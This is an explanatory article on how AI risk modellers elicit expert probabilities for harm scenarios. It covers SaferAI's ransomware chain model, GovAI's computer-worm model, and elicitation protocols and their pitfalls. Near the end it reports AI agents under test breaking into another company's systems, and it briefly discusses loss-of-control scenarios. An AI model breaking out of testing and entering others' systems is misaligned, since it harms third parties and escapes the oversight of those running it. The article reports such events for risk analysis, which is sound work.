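# Expert-Elicited Scenario Probabilities in Quantitative Risk Models for Frontier AI

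## What elicited scenario probabilities are and why AI risk models use them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Most are currently large language models. Governments and the companies that build these models want to know how likely a given model is to contribute to serious harm, for example by helping a criminal group break into company networks or helping someone with little training grow a dangerous virus. Records of past events don't provide this probability, so since 2024 several research groups have estimated it by writing down the steps that would lead from the model to the harm, asking subject experts how likely or how large each step is, and combining the answers. Risk analysts call this questioning *expert elicitation* when it follows a set procedure and records the experts' uncertainty along with their estimates. An elicited scenario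 probability is the resulting estimate for a single step or for the whole chain.

### Risk, frequency and degree of belief

To a risk analyst, a risk consists of a scenario (something that could happen), its likelihood and its consequence. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick gave the definition this form in 1981. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, written at the non-profit SaferAI, turn it into a product. For harm that people cause on purpose with the help of an AI system, the expected harm in a year is

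$$R = N \times a \times p \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of actors who try, $a$ the number of attempts each makes in a year, $p$ the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ the harm from one success. These quantities are the scenario's *risk factors*. With invented numbers: 200 groups, ten attempts each, a 2% chance of success and $500,000 lost per success give 40 successful attacks and $20 million of expected damage a year. If AI doubled both the attempts and the chance of success, the damage would rise to $80 million. The $20 million is then the *baseline*, the estimate for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, and the difference is the *uplift*. The factor $p$ usually hides a chain of its own, since an attacker has to get in, move around and do the damage. Analysts multiply the probabilities of the steps, each on the condition that the earlier ones succeeded.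 Five steps at 50% leave an overall chance of about 3%.

The meaning of $p$ depends on how it was estimated. If 1,000 phishing campaigns against similar firms have led to 30 break-ins, then 3% is a sensible estimate for the next campaign, and data from further campaigns will refine it. Estimating a probability from a frequency in this way requires events that recur under roughly constant conditions and a record of how often they occur.

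A degree of belief measures how strongly a person expects something, given what that person knows. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert estimate for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. That is about one such epidemic every 330 years, and genetic engineering is only some fifty years old, so the figure could not have come from counting modern cases. Two experts can disagree about it without either having miscounted. Their beliefs still have to obey the rules of probability (someone who gives a step a 10% chance cannot give 20% to a chain that contains it), and they should change when new evidence arrives. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, says in a footnote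 that its percentages summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

In the SaferAI method, the interval an expert gives around an estimate expresses uncertainty about a factor's true value, not the natural variation from one attack to the next. An expert who is confident that ransoms average about $1 million may give a narrow interval, even if individual ransoms range from a few thousand dollars to tens of millions.

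In practice, risk models combine historical counts with expert beliefs. SaferAI gives its experts historical rates and case studies to start from. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 specialists, points out that experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no data to anchor on. Elicitation can work with less data than counting requires, but it still needs some.

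### Why the frequencies are missing

The most obvious reason to use elicited probabilities is that few harms so far can be traced to an AI system. Murray and colleagues judge AI incident reports too scarce for robust quantitative analysis. They note that biological weapons are a partial exception, because the absence of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. But that bound is too loose to separate worrying estimates from reassuring ones. Fifty years without an event is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a yearly rate as high as 6%, which is twenty times the biorisk panel's median.

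Where attacks do happen, the records are poor. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe complained of selective reporting and of damage estimates that differ widely between sources. Incident databases often record that an attack occurred but not which tools the attacker used. The common registers of software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's part in a case, even when other sources confirm it. As criminals build language models into their ordinary work, it also becomes harder to find attacks carried out without them, which are needed as a baseline for measuring uplift. Experiments with recruited participants, some with AI and some without, may become the only way to measure the difference.

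AI models also change faster than evidence accumulates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in none of ten attempts, while the company's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, completed it in six. Attack statistics gathered when the older model was current may therefore no longer apply. A rising attack rate is also hard to interpret, because model capability changes over the same period and an analyst cannot easily link a change in the rate to a particular level of capability.

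Regression and similar statistical methods need a long record of past cases, but some scenarios have no precedent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) at Berkeley, proposes Bayesian networks for such scenarios. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each variable has a probability that depends on the variables feeding into it. It can represent the conditions for a catastrophe that has never occurred, but experts have to supply the probabilities where no record exists.

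The shortage varies considerably by type of harm, and fraud has the best figures. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double the 2022 figure, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). For 2025, the FBI also counted AI-related complaints for the first time. It recorded over 22,000, with $893 million in losses, roughly 4% of the total reported, and thinks the true numbers could be higher, according to iTnews's *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims who don't realize that a caller's voice was synthetic won't mention AI in their complaints.

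The size of the baseline is uncertain even before AI is considered. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI's 2024 total of $16.6 billion as a lower bound and estimate worldwide cybercrime damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The larger figure is global and includes spending on defence, so the two are not directly comparable, but the tenfold interval shows how uncertain the total is even though data exist. Insurers, incident-response firms and security vendors hold records that could narrow the range for particular types of attack, such as ransomware. Research on how attackers use AI has also begun. Murray and colleagues cite an analysis by Rodriguez and others that draws on more than 12,000 real incidents. Such a collection shows where attackers use AI, but it is much harder to tell from it how many of those attacks would have failed without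 AI.

There is almost no evidence for estimating the probability of an epidemic that someone causes with AI assistance. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical biorisk threshold and concluded that the public evidence was too thin to defend one. Most existing tests measure knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, but there is no agreed test for the late stages of an attack, which matter most for the death toll. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, lacks even a baseline because the scenario does not exist without AI. Researchers can measure how models behave in test situations, and *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) combines such measurements into a score for how near a model is to the conditions in which control could fail. The score may be useful for ranking models, but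 it does not give an annual probability of loss of control.

### Capability thresholds and risk estimates

AI companies have so far managed these dangers mainly with *capability thresholds*, under which a company applies safeguard Y if tests show that its model can do X. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for instance, rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Such thresholds are practical because the company can test for them before release, in its own laboratory, without estimating anything about criminals or their victims.

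A company that tests only capabilities has not measured the risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI's main application of its method, that such a company cannot say how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they reduce it enough. Capability tests also tend to measure one skill at a time, although harm depends on how skills combine, who wants to use them and how well the targets defend themselves. Companies also word their thresholds differently. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which describes a risk but doesn't put a number on it.

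Two models from April 2026 show what this can lead to. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed it as High and introduced the safeguards for that rating. Mythos Preview completed the network six times but triggered no rule, because Anthropic had never set a cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy put the decision off, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that Anthropic held the model back voluntarily. Both companies were therefore cautious, but outsiders could have predicted or demanded that caution only from OpenAI.

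A risk model estimates harm, and should let its users say, for example, that if an AI model scores above a certain level on a test, they are 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. Regulators can compare such a figure with a limit, such as the American aviation requirement that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, already defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and a capability score cannot be compared with either figure. A risk model can also distinguish between ways of releasing the same system. Using illustrative values they chose themselves, Anterola and colleagues calculate that an AI model that causes unacceptable expected harm when anyone can reach it over the internet may be tolerable when only the company's staff use it.

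Another benefit, perhaps the most important while the numbers remain poor, is that people can notice when a quantitative claim is wrong. If a model predicts ten times the baseline damage and consistent yearly loss figures show no change, its builders have to revisit their factors. The same figures would not refute a claim of "significant" uplift.

Risk models have yet to deliver these benefits. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers in their cyber report for decisions at this stage. Risk models also still need capability tests, since they take test scores as inputs. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable quantity, such as a benchmark score, from which experts infer the value of a risk factor. The models rely on expert judgement most when inferring real-world attacks from test scores.

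### The vocabulary of elicitation

A typical question in the SaferAI studies is how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to an AI model could develop a particular type of malware, if a given programming task is the hardest one the model can solve. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies in that range. Under a good protocol, the expert also gives reasons, so that colleagues can challenge the thinking behind the estimate.

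In a *Delphi study*, experts answer such questions in several rounds. Between rounds they see the other participants' estimates and reasons, usually without names, and may revise their own. Anonymity makes experts less likely to defer to senior participants, and the exchange clears up disagreements that arise only because they read a question differently. Many Delphi studies aim for consensus, but a variant called the *IDEA protocol* (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) does not. Experts estimate alone, discuss the results as a group, and estimate again in private, and a formula then combines their estimates.

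*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them occur, and her 90% intervals contain the true value nine times in ten. Assessing a forecaster's calibration requires many questions with known answers, so a single forecast of a catastrophe is not enough.

*Pooling* combines several experts' probabilities into one, and the choice of formula can change the result substantially. If one expert says 1% and another says 20%, the ordinary average is 10.5%, while the geometric mean (the square root of the product) is about 4.5%.

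### The main efforts so far

In 2025, SaferAI ran a pilot linking one cybersecurity benchmark to risk estimates, then built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks and ran a Delphi study with nine experts on one of them. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about epidemics. At GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, Luca Righetti wrote *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which converts capability-test results into risk estimates, and he and John Halstead did similar work on AI-enabled computer worms. Berkeley's CLTC published its proposal for setting cyber risk thresholds with Bayesian networks in January 2026. In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute extended its standing panel of AI experts to this area, collecting forecasts of major AI-driven harm and cybercrime losses.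 MIT's 272-expert Delphi study also appeared in June. In July, Anterola and colleagues tried to put company thresholds on a common scale, and in September, Jackson and colleagues compared the SaferAI and Berkeley methods.

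## Writing a harm scenario that experts can put numbers on

If a researcher asks two security specialists how much damage AI-assisted hacking will do next year, one may picture an amateur sending fake invoices and the other a foreign intelligence service inside a power grid. Their estimates will differ for reasons unrelated to AI. Before asking for any figure, risk modellers therefore choose one attacker, one kind of victim and one method, and divide the attack into parts small enough for an expert to judge.

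### Actor, target and method

Murray and colleagues classify attackers using the RAND Corporation's scale of operational capacity (OC). It runs from OC1, an operation that one person with limited skills could carry out in a few days on $1,000, to OC5, which takes about a thousand specialists, years of work and up to $1 billion. They group targets by starting from the American and British government lists of critical infrastructure and merging sectors with similar weaknesses and similar enemies, so that banks, hospitals and IT companies form one group. They first described methods using categories that other researchers had drawn from real incidents, such as phishing and malware, but each category covered too little of an attack. Phishing may get an attacker a password, for example, but there is little loss until somebody uses it. They therefore wrote out whole attacks with the help of security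 experts.

Combining the three dimensions produces far more scenarios than a panel could estimate. Murray and colleagues narrowed them to nine by favouring attacks that have been common and removing unrealistic scenarios (hobbyists sabotaging critical infrastructure), near-duplicates, and those in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference.

| Scenario | Attacker | Victim | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
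| Phishing | OC1 | Wealthy or data-rich organisations | Social engineering, fraudulent business email |
| Data breach | OC2 | Wealthy or data-rich organisations | Bought passwords, data theft, extortion |
| Access broking | OC2 | Wealthy or data-rich organisations | Phishing, password-stealing malware |
| Denial of service | OC3 | Wealthy or data-rich organisations | Flooding a service with traffic |
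| Ransomware, small firms | OC3 | Small enterprises | Flaw in an internet-facing application, double extortion |
| Ransomware, large firms | OC3 | Large enterprises | Flaw in an internet-facing application, double extortion |
| Sabotage, small facilities | OC4 | Small critical infrastructure | Moving from office IT into control systems |
| Sabotage, large facilities | OC4 | Large critical infrastructure | Moving from office IT into control systems |
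| Espionage | OC5 | Government, defence, communications | Malware that changes its form, data theft |

The two ransomware models differ only in the size of the victim, and so do the two sabotage models. The modellers can therefore compare the models in each pair for signs that AI helps the same attackers take on larger and better-defended organisations.

Seven of the nine models show higher risk with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI, but Murray and colleagues had already excluded the scenarios in which they expected no uplift, so the count is weak evidence about how often AI helps attackers in general. The researchers also measure all harm in dollars, so a ransomware attack that delays treatment in a hospital counts only for its financial cost.

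An expert can say more about a ten-person gang attacking a small firm through a flaw in its web software than about "organised crime", but a narrower scenario covers a smaller share of all cybercrime. Murray and colleagues report that they often had to narrow scenarios to make estimates more accurate, and that covering more of the total risk at the same accuracy would take many more models.

### Turning the scenario into four numbers

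Each scenario needs its own values for the four factors in $N \times a \times p \times h$. Analysts could merge the number of actors and the attempts per actor into "attacks per year", but they then couldn't tell which of the two had changed. If AI doubles the number of attacks, it matters to the police and the AI model's developer whether twice as many gangs are attacking or the same gangs are attacking twice as often.

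The word "attempt" needs a definition too. An access broker is a criminal who steals passwords and sells them to other criminals. Suppose he sends a phishing email to 1,000 people, each of whom has a 0.1% chance of installing the malware. If the whole mailing is one attempt, the chance of at least one infection is about 63%. If each email is an attempt, it is 0.1%. Either definition works, but an expert who counts mailings for $a$ and emails for $p$ will be wrong by a factor of about 600. Murray and colleagues counted single attacks and set the steps that belong to the whole mailing at 100%. (Ambiguous wording had already caused trouble in SaferAI's 2025 malware pilot.)

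A scenario may also end before most of the harm begins. The broker's work is done once he puts the passwords on sale, and the larger loss comes when a buyer uses one to plant ransomware. Murray and colleagues modelled the broker in detail, then added a rough assumption about how often buyers succeed and what that costs. They suggest linking the broker model to the ransomware model in future.

Multiplying average values gives the expected harm only if the factors don't rise and fall together. But gangs take up an attack because it is profitable, so the number of gangs can rise with the harm each one causes. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, 50 gangs each cause $0.5 million of harm, and in the other, 150 gangs each cause $1.5 million. The average number of gangs is 100 and the average harm per gang is $1 million, so the formula gives $100 million, but the expected harm is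 $125 million. Defenders can have the opposite effect, since firms that are losing a lot of money spend more on security. SaferAI's models treat the factors as independent and hold defences constant. Modellers can add such links, but experts would then also have to estimate how strong each link is.

### The steps of a ransomware attack

In SaferAI's model for small firms, the attacker is an OC3 group, which RAND describes as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million to spend. The group breaks in through a flaw in software the firm exposes to the internet. It copies the firm's data, encrypts the originals, and demands money both to unlock the originals and to keep the copies private, a tactic called "double extortion".

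The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the non-profit MITRE maintains. It lists 14 *tactics*, which are attackers' goals, such as getting in, gaining higher privileges, moving from machine to machine, and taking data out. Each tactic has several *techniques*, which are particular ways of achieving it. Murray and colleagues considered mapping every route through one typical company network, as security engineers do with attack trees, but decided against it because networks differ too much, data at that level of detail barely exist, and experts would have to answer too many questions.

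A tactic becomes a step in the model only if failing at it would end the attack. Some tactics don't fit this rule well. A gang that does no reconnaissance never starts an attack, so that effect belongs in the number of attempts, and the modellers sometimes set the probability of success at reconnaissance to 100%. But good reconnaissance also makes later steps easier, and if AI improves it, the result reflects the improvement only when an expert remembers to raise the probability of a later step. Evading defences is also hard to treat as a separate step, because an attacker who is moving freely through a network has evidently evaded them, and counting evasion again would lower the result twice.

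The modellers split a tactic into techniques when AI's contribution would differ between them and the step is a real obstacle. They then have to say how the techniques combine:

- **AND**: the attacker needs all of them, and the probabilities multiply.
- **OR**: one success is enough, and the attacker can try them all. For two independent techniques, $P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A)P(B)$.
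- **CHOICE**: one success is enough, but the attacker can try only one. The result is an average, weighted by how often attackers choose each technique.

If two techniques work 40% and 30% of the time, the step succeeds 12% of the time under AND, 58% under OR, and 35% under CHOICE when attackers pick each equally often. The experts' answers are the same in all three cases, so the nearly fivefold difference between AND and OR comes from how the modeller thinks attackers behave. The OR formula also holds only if the techniques fail for unrelated reasons. If the same well-run firms stop both, the true figure is closer to 40% than to 58%.

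A Bayesian network combines the parts of the scenario. Its inputs are the AI model's results on two tests, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). Each uncertain factor (the probability of a step, the number of gangs, their attempts or the damage) depends on one of these results. The network combines the step probabilities into a chance of overall success, then combines that chance with the other three factors to estimate yearly damage. An analyst can enter a test result and get a distribution of yearly damage. The small-firm model has ten factors, and each expert estimates them at five levels of AI capability, which makes 50 sets of answers.

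To limit the number of steps they ask experts about, Murray and colleagues skip those that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time without AI. AI can raise the probability of completing such a step by a factor of 1.18 at most, but these increases compound across steps. With three such steps in a chain, the modellers could miss an increase of up to 63% in the chance of success.

Two simplifications are more serious. First, attackers often use a tactic several times, but experts must give one probability that covers every use. If a gang must move between machines three times, with a 70% chance of success the first time and 90% each time after that because the same trick works again, the correct probability is 57%, but an expert thinking of a single move would say 70%. Second, the model counts each step as either a success or a failure, and the attack fails if any step fails. Real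 attacks can still work when a step fails, since a gang that steals files but fails to encrypt them can still demand money. Murray and colleagues mention that the Cl0p gang, once known for double extortion, now increasingly relies on theft alone.

### What multiplication does to errors

Write $s_i$ for success at step $i$, and read the vertical bar as "given". Because every step has to succeed, the probability of the whole attack is

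$$P(\text{success}) = P(s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1) \times \cdots \times P(s_n \mid s_1, \dots, s_{n-1})$$

This is the product rule of probability, and it does not assume that the steps are independent. If each of five factors is 0.8, the attack succeeds with probability 0.33. An expert who estimates every factor ten points too low, at 0.7, gets 0.17, while one who estimates every factor ten points too high, at 0.9, gets 0.59. Few people could justify choosing between 0.7 and 0.9 for a single step, yet using one rather than the other throughout changes the overall probability by a factor of 3.5 with five steps and about 12 with ten.

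Errors in different directions partly cancel. If an expert is typically ten points off at each of the five steps, but in random directions, the total will typically be off by a little under 30%. The errors of a consistent optimist or pessimist don't cancel, so in a long chain a shared bias distorts the total more than random error does. The total is also more sensitive to errors at low-probability steps. An estimate that is ten points too low reduces the total by an eighth when the step's probability should be 0.8, but by half when it should be 0.2.

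A worse mistake is to estimate each step as if it were independent of the earlier ones. Suppose half of all small firms have poor security, so that attackers succeed at each step 90% of the time, and half have good security, so that they succeed 30% of the time. Averaged over all firms, each step has a 60% chance of success. An expert who answers "60%" for all five steps will put the chance of a successful attack at 8%. The real figure is 30%, almost four times higher, because attacks on poorly defended firms succeed 59% of the time and attacks on the others almost never do. An attacker who has passed the first step is probably inside a poorly defended firm, so the chance of passing the second is 75%. For the later steps it rises to 84%, 88% and 89%.

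SaferAI asks its experts to assume only that the previous step succeeded. Murray and colleagues argue that this gives the same total as assuming that all the earlier steps succeeded. That is true if nobody can complete a step without completing all the earlier ones, but they also note that ATT&CK tactics don't always occur in a fixed order. In the example above, an expert who takes the question literally would answer 75% for every step after the first, and the total would be 19%, still well short of 30%. The question should therefore say that *all* the earlier steps succeeded. Fixing the AI model's test result accounts for some of the dependence between steps, since a capable AI system helps with several of them, but not for the dependence caused by differences between victims. The pooling rule determines how to carry several experts' answers along the chain.

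### A computer-worm model with fewer parts

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in the GovAI paper *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, break down a cyberattack into three quantities rather than a long chain. A worm is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself, and they look at worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. They model these on WannaCry and NotPetya, two attacks from 2017 that they think caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage, respectively.

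They limit the model to a few factors so that readers can see which assumptions drive the result and try out others. Each extra factor also adds a modelling choice that outsiders find hard to check, and correlated factors amplify the model's errors.

Halstead and Righetti looked for the main obstacle for attackers by examining how the two worms came about. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools that the American National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, other attackers had built both worms around them. This suggests that the hard part is what Halstead and Righetti call an "elite exploit", a program that takes control of a widely used system over a network without the victim doing anything.

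For each of five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, the model has a *capability* (the chance that an attacker of this class could launch such a worm within a year), a *willingness* (the chance that at least one of them would do it if able) and the damage. Capability times willingness gives $p_i$, the chance of an attack from class $i$. The chance of at least one attack from any class is

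$$1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

and multiplying this by the damage gives the expected loss from the first big worm of the year. The authors stop at the first because it would change everything afterwards, by frightening companies into better security or by inspiring imitators. They concede that willingness depends on how many attackers a class contains, and that a separate factor for their number, like SaferAI's $N$, might have been better.

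This formula does assume independence between the classes of attacker. The two worms of 2017 cast doubt on that assumption, since a state in the fourth class launched one and a state in the fifth class launched the other, both with tools from the same leak. If a single event can equip several classes at once, bad years will cluster, and a model that counts only the first attack won't capture this clustering.

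Estimating a single factor, such as damage, can take a lot of work. Halstead and Righetti tried extrapolating WannaCry's spread from its rate before a researcher found its kill switch, assuming no computer had the protective update. With infections doubling every 1.2 hours, another 13 hours would have brought the damage to $3.9 trillion. They don't believe this figure, since companies would have unplugged their machines and the worm would have run out of new victims. In worm scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's, the damage is between $85 billion and $193 billion. Halstead and Righetti settled on a range of $1 billion to $150 billion for their calculation and did not ask the survey participants about it.

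Those participants estimated capability and willingness, first under current conditions and then assuming that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write elite exploits. In the second case, expected damage from the first worm rose by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti describe the evidence behind many of the inputs as fragmentary and want readers to treat the results as orders of magnitude. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters took part in the first wave of the survey, but only four experts took part in the second, few enough that one unusual opinion can shift the median considerably. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the report, and participants could not revise their answers after discussion.

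### Asking for the parts or for the total

If the chain can go wrong in so many ways, it may be better to describe the AI model to the experts and ask how much damage they expect. An expert answering that question can allow for things a fixed formula leaves out, such as more gangs taking up a profitable attack, defenders using the same AI model to repair their software, or a government stepping in once losses mount. She can also use everything she knows about the AI model, not just its score on a test. The chain could also hide most of the uncertainty if experts agree on every step but not on the total. They must then disagree about how the steps fit together, which the modeller decided without them.

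The modellers reply that narrow questions make it more likely that everyone has the same scenario in mind, so that differences between answers reflect real differences of opinion. Murray and colleagues hope that published numbers for each factor will let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". The worm survey supports this. Authors, experts and superforecasters gave estimates of total damage within about a factor of ten of each other, but disagreed substantially about which attackers would cause it. That matters for policy because participants expected safeguards on AI models to hold back unskilled hackers much more than states. A single question about total damage would not have revealed the disagreement. Defenders can also use a breakdown to see where attackers get stuck. In SaferAI's ransomware model, attackers without AI find it harder to gain higher privileges than to move between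 machines, while the reverse is true for attackers with the best AI of late 2025.

There is little evidence on which approach is more accurate. Halstead and Righetti cite studies in which breaking an estimate into parts sometimes made it more accurate. They also cite forecasting research in which simple models do as well as complex ones or better, especially when data are sparse. None of this work tested experts on AI-assisted attacks.

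Halstead and Righetti's own survey comes closest to a comparison, because they also asked for direct estimates, in two forms. In the first, participants estimated the probability that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Assuming no further AI progress, the median expert's answer implied expected damage of $2.4 billion a year, and the median superforecaster's implied just under $1 billion. These figures are roughly in line with the historical average of about $1 billion a year, based on two major worms since 2009. In the second, participants spread their probability over ranges of total yearly damage, and the expected values were about ten times higher than the historical figure. Halstead and Righetti find this implausible, since the largest attacks should account for most of the damage anyway.

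The top of the scale is a likely cause. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance to losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If a typical loss in that range is $3 trillion, that probability alone adds almost $3 billion a year to the expected loss. Few people can tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, but the answer to this question depends on the difference. So small errors still have large effects when experts are asked for the total directly, and experts seem to do better at estimating the probability of one well-defined event.

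The comparison can't show that the decomposed figures are right, because two past attacks are a poor benchmark and the authors supplied the damage estimate in the decomposed version. A proper test would divide experts at random, ask one half for the factors and the other half for the total, and use a type of attack whose losses later become known. In the meantime, it makes sense to ask both ways, as Halstead and Righetti did. A large gap between the answers suggests the model lacks something the experts consider important, or that one of the questions is flawed.

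### What the list of scenarios leaves out

Even perfect estimates for all nine SaferAI scenarios would not add up to the total cyber risk from an AI model. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues write that deciding whether to release a model requires scenarios that represent a large enough part of the risk. They do not say how much of the risk the nine scenarios cover, and it is hard to see how they could, since that would require estimating the risk from everything outside the list.

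If amateurs have never attacked the control systems of a uranium plant, the baseline has zero actors and zero attempts. Any multiple of zero is still zero, so if AI makes such an attack possible, the expert has to come up with an absolute number instead of adjusting a known one. For threats that nobody has thought of, Murray and colleagues say that modellers would need a completely different approach.

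In all nine scenarios, a person or a state decides to attack and uses AI as a tool. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. There was no gang to count under $N$ and no criminal motive from which to estimate attempts. Murray and colleagues had explicitly limited their cyber models to misuse, and the incident doesn't contradict their figures. But anyone who treats the nine models as a summary of the cyber risk from frontier AI will miss this kind of event. A modeller could now write a scenario for it by counting test runs instead of gangs and estimating the chance, per run, that agents break out and enter someone else's systems. Before July 2026, the preference for historically common attacks would have been a reason to leave it out.

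Another way to build the list is to start with what the AI system can do and access, and ask what harm could follow, with or without a human attacker. Wisakanto and others proposed such a method in 2025. This approach is more likely to identify accidents during testing, but Murray and colleagues think it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios, and a panel of experts has time for only a few.

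## Running the panel and turning answers into distributions

SaferAI asked human experts about only one of its nine scenarios, the ransomware attack on small firms. Murray and colleagues estimate that a single scenario takes up to a month of part-time work, and few people have the knowledge to do it. The study followed the IDEA protocol, in which experts make private estimates, hold a group discussion, and then make a second round of private estimates.

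### Recruiting and briefing

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists who had an established record in the field or had taken part in similar studies. Nine agreed, and the researchers describe them as a convenience sample.

For their earlier malware pilot, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues invited 20 people to a two-hour online workshop about one step of an attack. Eleven accepted, nine attended, and two of those left after the first hour. Seven answered every question, but the researchers also discarded answers from two experts who had misread what was being asked. Participants had 15 minutes for each of five questions: seven and a half to read the material and make an estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise it. The ransomware panel instead worked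 through its questions over weeks.

Participants in the pilot kept asking for details, such as how well the company defended itself, how good the gang was at using AI, and how much time it had. The later scenario is much more specific. For instance, the gang uses ransomware supplied by a larger operation, and its victims have 75 to 250 employees, yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million, and basic security. Experts also received baseline values for attacks without AI, for example that attackers break in 60% of the time and that about 30% of victims pay.

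The panel estimated ten factors: the number of gangs, the attacks each makes per year, six probabilities along the chain, the ransom, and the cost of recovery. Security specialists rarely have to state a probability in their daily work, so SaferAI's method includes forecasting advice and practice questions.

### Using a benchmark task as a yardstick

Nobody has data linking an AI model's test score to the success rate of real criminals, so the experts have to estimate the link. The researchers ask them to imagine an AI model and show them the hardest task it can solve. The imagined model succeeds at this task more than nine times in ten, solves all the easier ones, and usually fails at harder ones. The experts also assume that the criminals have full access to the model, without safeguards. Each expert then estimates the factor in question, such as how often the criminals would gain administrator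 rights, and repeats this for the next task.

Murray and colleagues encourage experts to consider what else such an AI model could do, beyond the skills the task requires. An answer therefore depends on both how capable the expert thinks the model is in general and how much they think that would help a gang.

The ransomware panel saw five tasks from Cybench and five from BountyBench. The researchers generally used Cybench for factors that involve cryptography or inventive use of tools, and BountyBench for factors that involve exploiting flaws in live systems. They ranked the Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took, although a task can take a long time because it is tedious rather than difficult. BountyBench has no comparable measure, so they had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and checked part of the result against an expert's ranking.

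Experts' answers about a hypothetical AI model stay usable after new models are released, because once someone has tested a new model, an analyst can look up the answers for the matching level. But real models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result Murray and colleagues had in late 2025 came from an OpenAI system that solved 5 of 47 tasks, which they had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. They added up these ranks to get 113, noted that the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and treated the system as if it could solve exactly the 14 easiest tasks, although it had failed 12 of those and solved three much harder ones.

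The human panel hadn't seen the 14th task, so the researchers used the nearest easier task among the five it had seen. That task is ranked 13th in the report's text but 16th in its table of tasks. If the table is right, the researchers' rule should have led them to the task ranked 3rd, and the panel's results for "current" AI on these factors apply to a more capable model than the researchers meant to describe.

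The experts also had doubts about the benchmarks. In the workshop, some thought the fourth BountyBench task was closer to a real break-in than the fifth, so the harder task wasn't necessarily the more worrying one. Many also found it hard to judge what a coding test implies about getting victims to pay. One argument was that older AI models tended to be good at everything or nothing, so a strong coder was probably a strong negotiator, but newer training methods can produce models that excel at technical work without writing any better. If so, a high Cybench score is weaker evidence of skill at extortion than it used to be.

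### The four-part question

For every combination of factor and difficulty level, the expert answers four questions in a fixed order. The first is, "Realistically, what do you think the lowest plausible value for [event X] will be?" The expert then gives the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the range contains the true value.

In the IDEA format, the expert first chooses a range and then judges how likely it is to contain the true value. Asking for a 90% interval would be simpler, but people tend to make such intervals too narrow, so the truth falls outside them far more than 10% of the time. Murray and colleagues adopted the IDEA format because a guide to the protocol by Hemming and others reports that it reduces overconfidence. Asking for the extremes before the best guess should also help, because an expert who has already written down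 "70%" may simply set the limits a little above and below that number.

In each round, an expert gives 50 sets of four numbers, with written reasons for each set. That makes 200 numbers per round and 400 over the whole study.

### Discussion and second estimates

Before the workshop, the researchers collect the first estimates and look for trends and large disagreements. At this stage they summarise the group's answers with the median, so that one extreme answer doesn't skew the summary. In the ransomware panel, superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) led the online discussion and questioned the experts about their reasoning. The experts then received a summary and made their second estimates alone, with the option of keeping their first ones.

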